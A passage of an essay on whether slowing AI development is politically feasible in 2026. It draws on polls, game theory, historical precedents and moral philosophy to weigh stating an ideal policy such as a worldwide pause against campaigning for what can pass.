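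Basing scores on past experience also lowers them for anything new. But solar panels became cheap much faster than most energy models had assumed, and governments can also do things they haven't done before.

The finding about institutions applies only partly to AI. Cutting emissions worldwide takes competent government in nearly every country. But a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and the chips they use come from a few places whose governments can enforce rules on large firms. A slowdown would therefore depend less on administrative ability than climate policy does, and more on whether governments want it and trust each other.

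### Errors in judging public support

Politicians who call a policy infeasible are often guessing about voters. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron tested such guesses in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018). In 2012 and 2014 they surveyed candidates for state legislatures, including sitting members, and 3,765 politicians estimated how many of their constituents supported various policies. Broockman and Skovron compared the answers on nine issues with estimates of opinion in each district.

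Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans made the larger errors. An earlier paper on the 2012 survey found that conservative politicians overestimated their constituents' conservatism by more than 20 percentage points on average. Republican voters were especially likely to contact legislators, which Broockman and Skovron suspect partly explains the bias. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues later found a similar conservative bias among 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

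Ordinary people make similar mistakes about each other's views. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to estimate national support for several climate policies, including a carbon tax and a requirement to generate all electricity from renewable sources. Actual support ranged from 66% to 80%, but the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%. Those averages are too low to be explained by the fact that people often guess around 50% when they have no idea.

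These mistakes can keep a popular policy off the agenda. A legislator who thinks it would lose doesn't propose it, and voters who think they are in a minority don't ask for it.

The main polls on AI ask people for their own views, not their guesses about other people's, so they can't show whether Americans underestimate support for a slowdown. Texas provides weaker evidence about politicians' judgment. Governor Greg Abbott had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Attorney General Ken Paxton also changed his position abruptly, and that both men then lost statewide races.

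Politicians may have misread voters at first, or voters may have changed their minds. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg polling in which opposition to data centers rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer. A politician's accurate estimate of opposition from early in the year would have been 12 points too low by the summer.

### What Americans say about slowing AI

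Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

This worry predates the AI incidents of the summer. In February, 63% of respondents chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. But they give no sign that opinion about the pace of AI changed much in between.

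In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully to advancing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But in a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, most people wanted to slow AI without stopping it, and most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China does (CBS News, 2026, *Will AI harm humans?*). Those two wishes conflict if America slows down alone, but much less if China slows down too or if export controls on chips hold China back.

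These polls may exaggerate how much support a slowdown law would have, because people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without considering a law's drawbacks. Support can also fall once a campaign begins, as it did before Washington State's 2018 vote on a carbon fee. In an October poll, 50% of voters favored the fee and 36% opposed it. Oil companies paid for most of a $30 million campaign against it, and only 43% voted for it in November. A politician who guessed 43% that summer would have seemed to be underestimating support, even though the guess matched the eventual vote.

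The same doubt applies to the studies of misperception. They compare politicians' guesses with polls, but feasibility depends on how many supporters would remain after hearing the costs and the other side's arguments. The studies are therefore good evidence that people misjudge current opinion, but weaker evidence that a policy would win.

Support for slowing AI also rests on different fears. In an October 2026 poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and only 33% that it would cause human extinction. That fits Leicht's warning that people worried about catastrophe would be a minority in any coalition for a pause, although a third is a large minority.

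### Waiting for the other side

A slowdown can also be infeasible because each side believes the other won't join. People often compare AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the hare if the other won't.

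In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does and 10% if both hold back. What each country should do also depends on how much it values the possible futures. We'll assume you value a world led by your own country at 1, a world led by your rival at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. We'll also assume that if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first.

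| Expected value to you | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You race | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the rival slows, you do better by slowing (0.675 against 0.50). If it races, you do better by racing (0.35 against 0.20). Let *p* be the probability you give to the rival slowing. You should slow if

0.675*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) > 0.50*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 46%. If both governments put the chance at 30%, both will race, and each will feel that events proved it right. If both put it at 60%, both will slow. The dangers and the values are the same in each case, so the pessimistic forecast helps to make itself true.

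The result depends on how much each country fears the other's leadership. If each valued a world led by its rival at less than about 0.11, and a shared world still halfway between that and a world it led itself, it would do better by racing even when the rival slowed. This would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and only enforcement or another change in incentives could get both countries to slow.

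A government that doesn't believe in the danger may not fit either game. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and a leader who means that has no safety reason to slow down even if China does. Such a leader may need to be persuaded that the danger is real before any agreement can be reached.

The heads of AI companies sometimes talk like the hunters in this game, willing to cooperate if others do. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Amodei said there that he was confident that, without competition from China, he and Hassabis could agree on the pace of development. The following month, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, which illustrates the game's other outcome, where players who doubt that others will cooperate act alone.

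Such statements are only weak evidence that the speakers would slow down. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player in a game like this wants the other to cooperate even if he plans not to. In the table, a country that races gets 0.50 if its rival slows and 0.35 if it doesn't, so even a country that plans to race gains by promising restraint. A company would be more convincing if it let outsiders check what it was training, or agreed in advance to a penalty for breaking its word. These steps would raise *p*, and a government could take some of them before anyone agreed to slow down.

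### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies in an open letter to pause for six months. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt opposed the pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. Bill Gates asked who could stop and whether every country would agree to stop. Also in March, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown and warned that otherwise everyone on Earth would die. The White House press secretary laughed when a reporter asked about this at a briefing.

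People who predicted in 2023 that nobody with power would take an AI slowdown seriously were wrong. By late 2026, Amodei and several members of Congress were calling for one.

The November election added evidence about voters. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The winner in Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium on building the centers. Ballots in ten states also included 41 local measures to restrict data centers. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the industry's side won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

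In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. That doesn't mean the issue decided the election, since people can name many major factors when a pollster suggests them. Voters worried more about the economy, the cost of gasoline, corruption and the state of democracy, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were not the most crucial issue.

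The local votes are better evidence than polls in one respect, because they had consequences. But someone who votes against a nearby data center avoids the noise and higher electricity bills, and loses little if the company builds it in another state. So these votes don't show that people would accept slower medical research or weaker economic growth in return for safer AI.

By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on the most capable AI models. Democratic majorities were on the way, but some obstacles to such a law have nothing to do with public opinion. Lau and colleagues report that several incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take issues away from their own committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation that month, but a caucus can't bring a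 bill to the floor.

The study of 98 lobbying issues gives a rough starting point of a 6% chance of any policy change within two years when the administration is opposed. The chance may be higher for AI, which attracts more attention now than most of those issues did, but a slowdown law would also be a much bigger change than most. Such a law remains improbable before Trump leaves office in January 2029. This is the second of the four claims, and we can infer little from it about what a different president could do.

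### Precedents for technological restraint

Governments and scientists have held back other technologies. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists generally complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year replaced the pause with safety rules. In December 2024, 38 scientists urged that nobody create "mirror" bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life and might escape immune defenses. Some of the scientists had been working towards creating such organisms.

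Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI because they give a country military power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties helped, and so did American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own. Inspectors could also watch for enriched uranium and plutonium, which, like advanced AI chips, are hard to make.

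Other attempts failed. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Several major powers refused to sign the renewal in 1907, and both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge program to make them after joining.

These examples refute the claim that people can never restrain a powerful technology. But we can't use them, or other famous cases, to estimate how often restraint succeeds. The successes also differ from AI because a country that slows AI gives up income as well as military strength. No company was earning billions of dollars from mirror bacteria, and businesses have no use for nuclear weapons.

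The scale of the effort may matter less to its feasibility than the motive for it. Carlsmith repeats an example from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. Governments can mount enormous efforts when they think survival depends on it. But the Allies could see the enemy's armies, while many people still doubt that AI is dangerous.

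### Whether the chance will last

Waiting could make an AI slowdown harder, though calling it "not possible yet" can suggest that there is plenty of time. Governments can currently find the largest training runs because those runs need so many chips. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 of the same chips in four years. Many more companies and governments could then train it, and inspectors would have many more places to watch.

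The industry's political position could strengthen as well. If hospitals, armies and pension funds come to depend on advanced AI, a slowdown will threaten more people than it does now. And if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a dangerous advance could happen before Congress has time to hold a hearing.

Carlsmith expects political will to grow, and he thinks AI could also supply new tools for making restraint work. But public demand for a slowdown might peak only after AI chips have spread too widely to control.

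Governments can reduce that risk without deciding now whether to slow down. They can record where the most advanced chips go, develop inspections that protect secrets, and pass laws that allow a pause under stated conditions. In their July 2026 letter, the employees asked the US government to start work on such tools. If opinion then changes suddenly, as it did on data centers in 2026, officials would have these tools ready.

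## Whether to state the ideal when one expects something worse

A slowdown law is improbable before 2029, so people who want one have to decide what to say in the meantime. According to premise 5, they should publicly state only what is feasible. That sounds like ordinary prudence, but "calling for a slowdown" can mean four different acts:

1. saying what would be best;
2. saying what one expects to happen;
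3. campaigning for a policy;
4. voting for or against a particular text.

A researcher can believe that a worldwide pause would be best, give it a 2% chance of happening, and spend her time campaigning for compulsory audits without contradicting herself. It would also be consistent for her, if she sat in Congress, to vote against a national moratorium that had no export controls.

A reason against one act can leave the others untouched:

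| Reason | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A worldwide pause has a 2% chance of happening | Spending years campaigning for it | Saying that it would be best |
| Lobbyists have removed the treaty from a pause bill | Voting for the bill | Campaigning for the original version |
| Nobody knows which kind of pause would work | Demanding one particular design | Saying that slower development would be safer |
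| A government job forbids campaigning | Speaking at a rally | Giving ministers an honest forecast |

The acts do influence one another. If the researcher's talk of a worldwide pause made senators stop listening to her about audits, she would have a reason to keep the ideal to herself. But she would need evidence that senators react this way, because the pause being unlikely doesn't show that they do.

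### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have a well-known puzzle about aiming for the best when someone will probably fall short. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) describes a Professor Procrastinate, whom a journal asks to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting off the work, and the book will get no review. If he declines, someone less qualified will write a passable one.

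Suppose a good review is worth 100, a passable one 60 and no review 0. Under actualism, what the professor ought to do depends on what he would do afterwards. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 60, so he should decline. Under possibilism, it depends on what he could do afterwards. He should accept, because he could then write the good review and only his own habits would stop him.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can bring about the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a version of the story in which a student dies because the professor breaks his promise. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline if he won't write it.

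Actualism seems too lenient, since the professor escapes a duty by being lazy. It also seems to imply conflicting duties. He ought to accept and write the review, because that has the best result of anything he could do, yet he also ought to decline. Jackson and Pargetter agreed that an ethical theory must not imply duties that a person can't fulfill together.

They argued that theirs doesn't. The professor has a duty to decline only because he wouldn't write the review, so if he did accept and write it, the duty would disappear (*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations*, Philosophy, et cetera, 2009). They also held that the options we should compare depend on the question we ask, so "Should he accept?" and "Should he accept and write the review?" can have different answers (*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, same blog, 2009).

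### From the professor to a legislature

Suppose Congress is in the professor's position. It could pass a careful slowdown law, with export controls, money for safety research and a rule for ending the slowdown, but if it took up the subject, it would pass a hasty moratorium instead. A possibilist would say that Congress ought to take up the subject and pass the careful law, while an actualist would say that it ought to leave the subject alone, which is close to Leicht's advice.

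The comparison is imperfect, mainly because the professor is deciding about his own conduct and a campaigner isn't. Members of Congress who say "we would botch it" are admitting a fault they could correct, whereas a campaigner who says the same of Congress is describing other people's behavior and so can't be excusing her own laziness. Actualism is therefore easier to defend as a guide for campaigners than for legislators.

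Philosophers have also considered what a friend should tell the professor. If she knows he won't write the review, she should presumably tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepted this and concluded that the best advice is sometimes false. In his example, hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what adults tell him, so nobody should tell him to turn right.

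The friend has a better option, because the professor isn't so contrary. She can tell him that he ought to accept and write the review, but that he should decline if he isn't going to write it. This advice is both true and useful. A campaigner can speak to Congress in the same way. She has an extra reason to avoid a convenient falsehood, because voters, officials and foreign governments will hear it too.

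The story also makes the professor's failure certain, while nobody can be certain what Congress will do. Campaigners can sometimes change its behavior, or withdraw their support before a vote. Suppose a careful law is worth 100, a hasty moratorium −25 and no law 0. Suppose too that once Congress takes up the subject it will pass one of the two laws, and that *p* is the chance that it passes the careful one. Getting Congress to start is worthwhile if

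100*p* − 25(1 − *p*) > 0

which is true when *p* is above 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should advise against starting, and someone who puts it at 30% should advise in favor. The two can agree completely about which law would be best.

### Nirvana and unicorns

Economists have long complained about people who compare the real world with a perfect one. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, called this the nirvana approach. People who take it conclude that an existing arrangement is inefficient because it falls short of an ideal. Demsetz wanted them to compare the existing arrangement with others that could exist. He was replying to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets spend too little on invention.

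Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces his list of three fallacies that the nirvana approach encourages. Each has a counterpart in arguments for slowing AI:

- The "grass greener" fallacy: someone sees companies racing and assumes that a government agency would be more careful.
- The "free lunch" fallacy: someone counts the safety that a pause would bring but not the medical treatments it would delay.
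- The "people could be different" fallacy: someone designs a treaty that would work only if rival governments trusted each other.

In FEE's *Unicorn Governance* (2014), Michael Munger, an economist and political scientist at Duke University, proposes a test for policy ideas that rely on an idealized state. He thinks people who want more government often imagine a wise and benevolent state that is no more real than a unicorn. He asks them to write down what they want the state to do, then replace "the State" with "politicians I actually know", who face real voters and interest groups. If they still believe the sentence, he considers it worth discussing. For example, someone might write that the state should regulate the sale of high-performance electric cars. After the replacement, representatives from Michigan and other states that make parts for gasoline engines would regulate Tesla.

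Under this test, "The government should pause AI until it is safe" becomes, in December 2026, a proposal that President Trump and Congress should decide when AI is safe. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and congressional committees compete for control of the issue. Many people who like the original proposal would hesitate to support this version.

But a critic must also apply the test to the alternative. "The market will sort it out" then means letting executives who don't trust their rivals decide how fast to go, under the same president and Congress. Demsetz's own method requires that comparison. Conversable Economist notes that his argument doesn't show that all policies will turn out badly or defeat themselves.

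Munger's test is a good way to choose what to campaign for and how to vote. It has no bearing on whether a well-run pause would be best, because the replacement it calls for produces a different proposal.

### Unlikely ideals can still be right

The philosopher David Estlund coined the word "utopophobia" for an excessive fear of ideals. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), a summary of his book on the subject, he argues that a standard of justice isn't false merely because no society will ever meet it. He accepts that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but people are able to do many things they will never do.

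His example is Bill, who dumps his trash because he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Bill's selfishness doesn't excuse him, and the same selfishness wouldn't excuse Nina, Kim or even everyone on Earth. In the same way, "Congress will never pass a careful slowdown law" doesn't refute "Congress ought to pass one".

Estlund says he isn't defending practical proposals. Suppose a society ought to build certain institutions and comply with their rules. If its members won't comply, it may be better not to build the institutions. He calls duties like this "concessive", because they take for granted that somebody will do wrong. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *A Little Bit Utopian?* (2013), he adds that making a concession can be right, but that this "can hardly turn it into a non-concession". A campaigner may be right to accept a weak audit law, but she should still call it weak.

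So Estlund and the economists conflict less than they seem to. Demsetz accepted using an ideal as a standard for judging real alternatives, and Estlund accepts that expected failures affect what we should build. Moen (2022), in *How Do You Like Your Justice, Bent or Unbent?*, goes further and argues that Estlund and his critics disagree only about the meaning of "justice". The same confusion can arise over "we should pause AI", which one listener may take as a claim about the best outcome and another as a proposal for the next vote.

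By the theorem of the second best, a law that shares more features with a perfect pause can still leave the world in more danger than one that shares fewer. Advocates who use the ideal as a standard should therefore compare laws by how much danger would remain under each.

A more serious objection is that politics involves many people. Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, accepts Estlund's argument about a single person's duties but gives Professor Procrastinate an assistant who answers his invitations. The professor ought to accept and write the review, but the assistant knows he won't write it, so she ought to decline. Enoch thinks one person's duties in politics usually depend on other people's failures in this way, so Estlund has "been winning the battle" over individual duties but losing the war over politics. David Schmidtz, in *A Realistic Political Ideal*, also thinks the professor's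 case supports Estlund only within limits.

A campaigner is in the assistant's position. Congress's likely failures affect what she should ask it to do, but not whether it ought to do better. Other people's failures can add to someone's duties. In another of Enoch's examples, a bystander is allowed to leave a drowning swimmer to the lifeguard, but has to jump in if he knows the lifeguard won't. Similarly, if governments refuse to slow AI, the companies may have a stronger duty to do it themselves.

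Estlund has an example closer to the AI race. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Cutting without stitching would make the death agonizing. Both doctors go golfing. Something has gone badly wrong, even though Slice is right not to cut, since Patch won't be there to stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch, since Slice won't cut.

Estlund's solution is a requirement that applies to the two doctors' acts together without being either doctor's own duty. Both acts ought to happen, and if one doctor does his part, the other must do his. The United States and China could be in a similar position. Each might be right not to slow down alone, and it could still be true that both ought to slow down. Someone who asks only what America should do, given what China will do, will not consider whether both ought to slow down. The doctors could also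 telephone each other, as could the two governments, so each may at least have a duty to offer to cooperate.

### Whether tactical silence is lying

Philosophy therefore does not support premise 5 as a general rule. The dispute among people who worry about AI is mostly about honesty and tactics.

In a 2023 essay, Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe attacked the practice of stating only feasible aims. They had met many people who wanted AI progress to stop but thought that infeasible, and who advocated something milder in public. These people were careful to avoid outright lies, but Leahy and Gabe still called them liars. In their view, it is lying to hide your beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things".

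Leahy and Gabe also thought the silence did collective damage. When they asked for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. If many members privately agreed with them, each one who kept quiet made the others look more isolated. Similarly, Americans greatly underestimate each other's support for climate policy. But Leahy and Gabe did not count how many people privately agreed with them.

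One reader replied that most people don't consider it lying to mislead by omission, and that advocating a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't hide her preference for $20. Another reader doubted that most people at those organizations believed AI progress should stop. If they didn't, the essay was describing honest disagreement as concealment.

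The minimum-wage example suggests that silence misleads when listeners would have expected the person to speak. Nobody draws conclusions from a tax official's silence about AI. But if a prominent safety group praises the companies' voluntary policies for a year and never mentions that it would prefer a halt, listeners will reasonably assume that it is satisfied. If the group also calls those policies a sensible middle ground, it implies that a halt would go too far, which it can't honestly say if it privately wants one.

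Silence is harder to justify after a direct question. In a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman's answer was about jobs too. After another witness objected that Altman had never named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. A reader of Leahy and Gabe's essay called that a lie of omission. The first answer is easy to excuse because Blumenthal had raised jobs. The second was true but much vaguer than Altman's earlier statement.

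Holden Karnofsky's "We're not ready", from the same month as Leahy and Gabe's essay, shows that an advocate can be open about the ideal and still campaign for less. He wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. His ideal pause would cover AI models, the hardware for training them and the algorithms, and it might have to last for decades, broken up by small steps forward. He doubted that the partial pauses a campaign might produce would be good, and he was promoting company safety policies instead. He wrote partly to keep people from assuming he opposed a pause just because he wasn't campaigning for one.

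Leahy and Gabe's standard also applies to people who campaign for a pause. Holly Elmore, who organizes protests, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, discussed this in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, published in October 2023. Miles said it felt "almost dishonest" to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. At a protest, he had carried a sign that said "Careful Now", partly because he couldn't think of a stronger slogan that he fully believed.

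Elmore replied that audiences take "Pause AI" as a broad message that AI is dangerous and that people can respond by not building it, rather than as a detailed policy. She thought a slogan could be less specific without being less true. She was also not very worried about giving people a picture of AI weighted towards its dangers, because she put the most serious issue first.

Miles's 20% doesn't by itself make campaigning dishonest. A surgeon can honestly recommend an operation with a 20% chance of making the patient worse, provided she tells the patient about the risk. A campaigner likewise needs to state the risk somewhere, such as on a website or in a speech, even if it won't fit on a sign. Elmore's tolerance for a one-sided picture is harder to defend, because if campaigners mislead people by not saying they would prefer a halt, they also mislead people by not mentioning serious doubts.

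The conversation also separated the question of whether a pause would be good from the question of whether campaigning for one would be, which campaigners often merge. Partway through, Miles said he was convinced that pausing would be better than not pausing, but not that campaigning for a pause would make the world better. By the end he wanted somebody to campaign, though not himself. Elmore knew a protest organizer who was unsure about a pause but more confident that advocating one was good. The organizer's position needs more care than Miles's original one, because campaigning for a policy in the hope of some other benefit, without admitting doubts about the policy, is the kind of tactical speech that Leahy and Gabe condemned.

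Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks how advocates speak matters as well as what they say. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people, including those who work in AI policy, to say what they believe "loudly and often". He argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's shame and treat the idea that AI could kill everyone as embarrassing if she seems embarrassed by it. They are more likely to see it as an obvious and serious threat if she does. He suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort for evidence that others will react badly.

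His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he has spent years defending a view that many people find extreme. A speaker who feigns confidence can also mislead people. But a speaker can be unsure of one claim and confident about another. Someone who can't decide whether the risk is 25% or 90% can still say confidently that either is far too high.

### Reasons for saying less

The most common argument for not stating the ideal is that doing so damages credibility. If a lobbyist tells a senator that she would like to stop AI progress, he may discount everything she says about audits. That risk was greater in 2023, when people at the White House laughed at a reporter's question about Yudkowsky's warning, than in 2026, when members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It still varies from one office to another.

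Hiding one's views can damage credibility too. Suppose openness would reduce the lobbyist's influence by 10%, and being caught hiding her views would reduce it by 40%. Hiding them preserves more influence on average only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. Someone who has discussed a halt with dozens of colleagues, or written about it on a public forum, should probably expect a higher chance. This calculation also leaves out the damage to other advocates, whom the senator may suspect of hiding something too.

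A better reason for brevity is that attention is limited. In a ten-minute meeting about one clause of an audit bill, a discussion of treaties could use up all the time. Miles worried that if an advocate makes three arguments, opponents will answer the weakest and appear to have won. Elmore had seen people misread even a simple message. At a protest demanding that Meta stop releasing its model weights, critics claimed she was implying that foreign companies couldn't build models as good as Meta's.

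An advocate who is short of time in a meeting with a senator doesn't have to raise her ideal policy, but she should answer honestly if the senator asks about it. She should also state it somewhere. She can publish her full view once and use each meeting to discuss the current proposal.

Some people have duties that limit what they may say. *Utopophobia as a Vocation*, an essay on the professional ethics of political theory, describes how firefighters depend on the officials who pay them, the engineers who design their equipment and the politicians who set their budget. Each has a different job, and the public suffers if any of them neglects it. A civil servant who drafts AI rules may similarly owe it to the public to carry out the government's policy without campaigning against it. Her silence misleads nobody who knows the rules of her job. But those rules don't allow her to give ministers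 a false forecast, and she may need to tell her superiors what would work best so that ministers can choose well.

An AI company's employee also has obligations, such as keeping trade secrets, but they don't normally cover his opinion on whether the world should slow down. Elmore thought that fear of losing job prospects was probably the biggest obstacle to advocacy, though she didn't know how realistic the fear was. Miles called it cowardice and said that nobody would be fired for speaking out, but he was outside the companies and didn't face that risk himself. The risk looks smaller since the employees' letter of July 2026, which some company leaders also signed. But that letter asked only for tools to slow AI, so it doesn't show how a company would treat an employee who publicly demanded a halt.

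These replies justify some people in speaking less often, or only when asked, but none justifies an advocate in denying her own view or in calling a compromise ideal when she thinks it is poor. Premise 5 therefore holds only as advice to particular people in particular meetings.

### Demanding one thing and expecting another

In 1831, the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison distinguished what he demanded from what he expected. When he launched his newspaper, *The Liberator*, that January, he called for all slaves to be freed immediately and apologized for endorsing gradual abolition in a speech 18 months earlier. He had also supported a plan to settle Black Americans in Africa, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's *To the Public*.

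Later that year, Garrison wrote that abolition would be gradual in the end, however earnestly abolitionists urged that it be immediate. They had never said that slavery would fall at a single blow, only that it ought to. He therefore saw no need to demand less than immediate abolition, even though he didn't expect it to happen.

The forecast proved inaccurate. Slavery in the South ended through a war and a constitutional amendment, and Garrison printed his paper until the amendment was ratified in 1865. He was also willing to accept an imperfect ally, backing Abraham Lincoln's re-election in 1864 even though Lincoln had proposed gradual emancipation less than two years earlier.

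An advocate of an AI slowdown can copy the separation but not the certainty. Slavery was wrong whatever its abolition might lead to, while the case for a pause depends on uncertain estimates of what AI will do and how rivals will respond. The statement of the ideal therefore needs a "probably", and the advocate should say which compromises she would accept and which she would oppose. Four sentences are enough:

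"The best policy would probably be for every leading country to pause building more powerful AI and let inspectors check that it had. I don't expect that before 2029. Until then I support compulsory audits and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model, although they would slow AI very little. I would vote against a national moratorium that had no export controls and no rule for ending it."

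## How demands beyond the attainable affect what is enacted

An advocate who says openly she would prefer a worldwide pause will probably not get one. Her demand can still affect what Congress does with a bill on AI audits, because senators, companies and voters will react to it. It could help the bill by making audits look moderate, by providing a ready plan when a crisis comes, or by giving her something to concede in a bargain. It could hurt the bill by provoking opponents or drawing attention away from it.

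### How an unmet demand could change a law

People who hope to make audits look moderate often talk about the Overton window. In the 1990s Joseph Overton, who worked at a Michigan think tank, arranged the possible policies on an issue in order, for example from no government schools to only government schools. The window is the few neighboring policies that politicians can safely support. Overton thought politicians mostly follow public opinion, so anyone who wants a policy outside the window has to persuade the public first. Popular accounts add that an extreme demand moves the window towards itself. To show that this had happened with AI, researchers would need to find that people who heard the demand for a pause became more favorable to audits than similar people who didn't.

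The economist Milton Friedman gave another reason for promoting policies that nobody would pass yet. In a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the "ideas that are lying around". He had argued for floating exchange rates in a 1953 essay, and the main currencies floated twenty years later, when the system of fixed rates broke down. Friedrich Hayek had similarly argued in 1949 that socialists had won over intellectuals through their "courage to be Utopian". Liberals who proposed only what seemed practicable, he wrote, had found that even this became impossible, because public opinion had changed and they had done nothing to guide it.

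The political scientist John Kingdon described the process in more detail in 1984. Officials worry about problems, specialists work out policies, and elections and the public mood change what politicians want. When all three line up, a "policy window" opens, often only briefly. Advocates who have spent years getting specialists used to an idea can use the window, while people who start drafting after the crisis tend to be too late.

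A law whose wording goes back to a proposal from before the crisis would be good evidence for this account. The AI Kill Switch Act looks like an example of such preparation, although it has not passed. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so they had presumably written most of it beforehand. That would also explain why the text might not have covered the attack. But Friedman and Hayek both argued from ideas that had succeeded, and a fair test would also count the plans that were available in a crisis but that everyone ignored. By 1973 governments had nearly run out of ways to defend fixed exchange rates, so they might have let their currencies float even if Friedman had never written about it.

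In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested a simple form of the bargaining idea. They asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo, and half agreed. Only one in six agreed when the zoo trip was the only request. In a second experiment, making the larger request first didn't help if a different person made the smaller one.

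That last result casts doubt on the hope that PauseAI's demands will help a separate group ask for audits. PauseAI might have to make the concession itself, and legislators would offer something in return only if they needed its support or feared what it might do next. PauseAI has no threat comparable to the ballot initiative that pushed California's legislators to pass their 2018 privacy law.

The case that strong demands provoke opponents and use up attention comes partly from *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), which reviews the two years after ChatGPT's release. Leicht argued that California's SB 1047 failed and left behind an organized opposition whose members now knew each other and knew which lines of attack to use. He expected them to be more effective next time.

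Critics of SB 1047 were only partly right. California passed SB 53 within a year of SB 1047's veto, though without audits, and Illinois then passed a law with audits. The industry's political spending did grow enormously, but blaming SB 1047 for that would require evidence that donors were reacting to the bill, and not simply protecting a business that had become much bigger.

Leicht also thought that advocates had damaged their credibility by raising the alarm too early. Some had stressed the danger that AI would help people make new pathogens, and officials trusted them less when tests suggested that the models of the time gave limited help. He would have preferred advocates to concentrate on building government AI safety institutes, which met little resistance and could make recommendations once the risks were clearer. He acknowledged that this advice is less persuasive if AI could become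 dangerous without warning.

Congress and the states took AI risk far more seriously in 2026 than in 2024, so the early warnings did not permanently exhaust their attention. A strong demand could still crowd out a milder one within a single session of Congress. Evidence of this would be an audit bill stalling while a committee held hearings on a ban, but no committee has taken up the superintelligence ban.

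### Experiments on radical flanks

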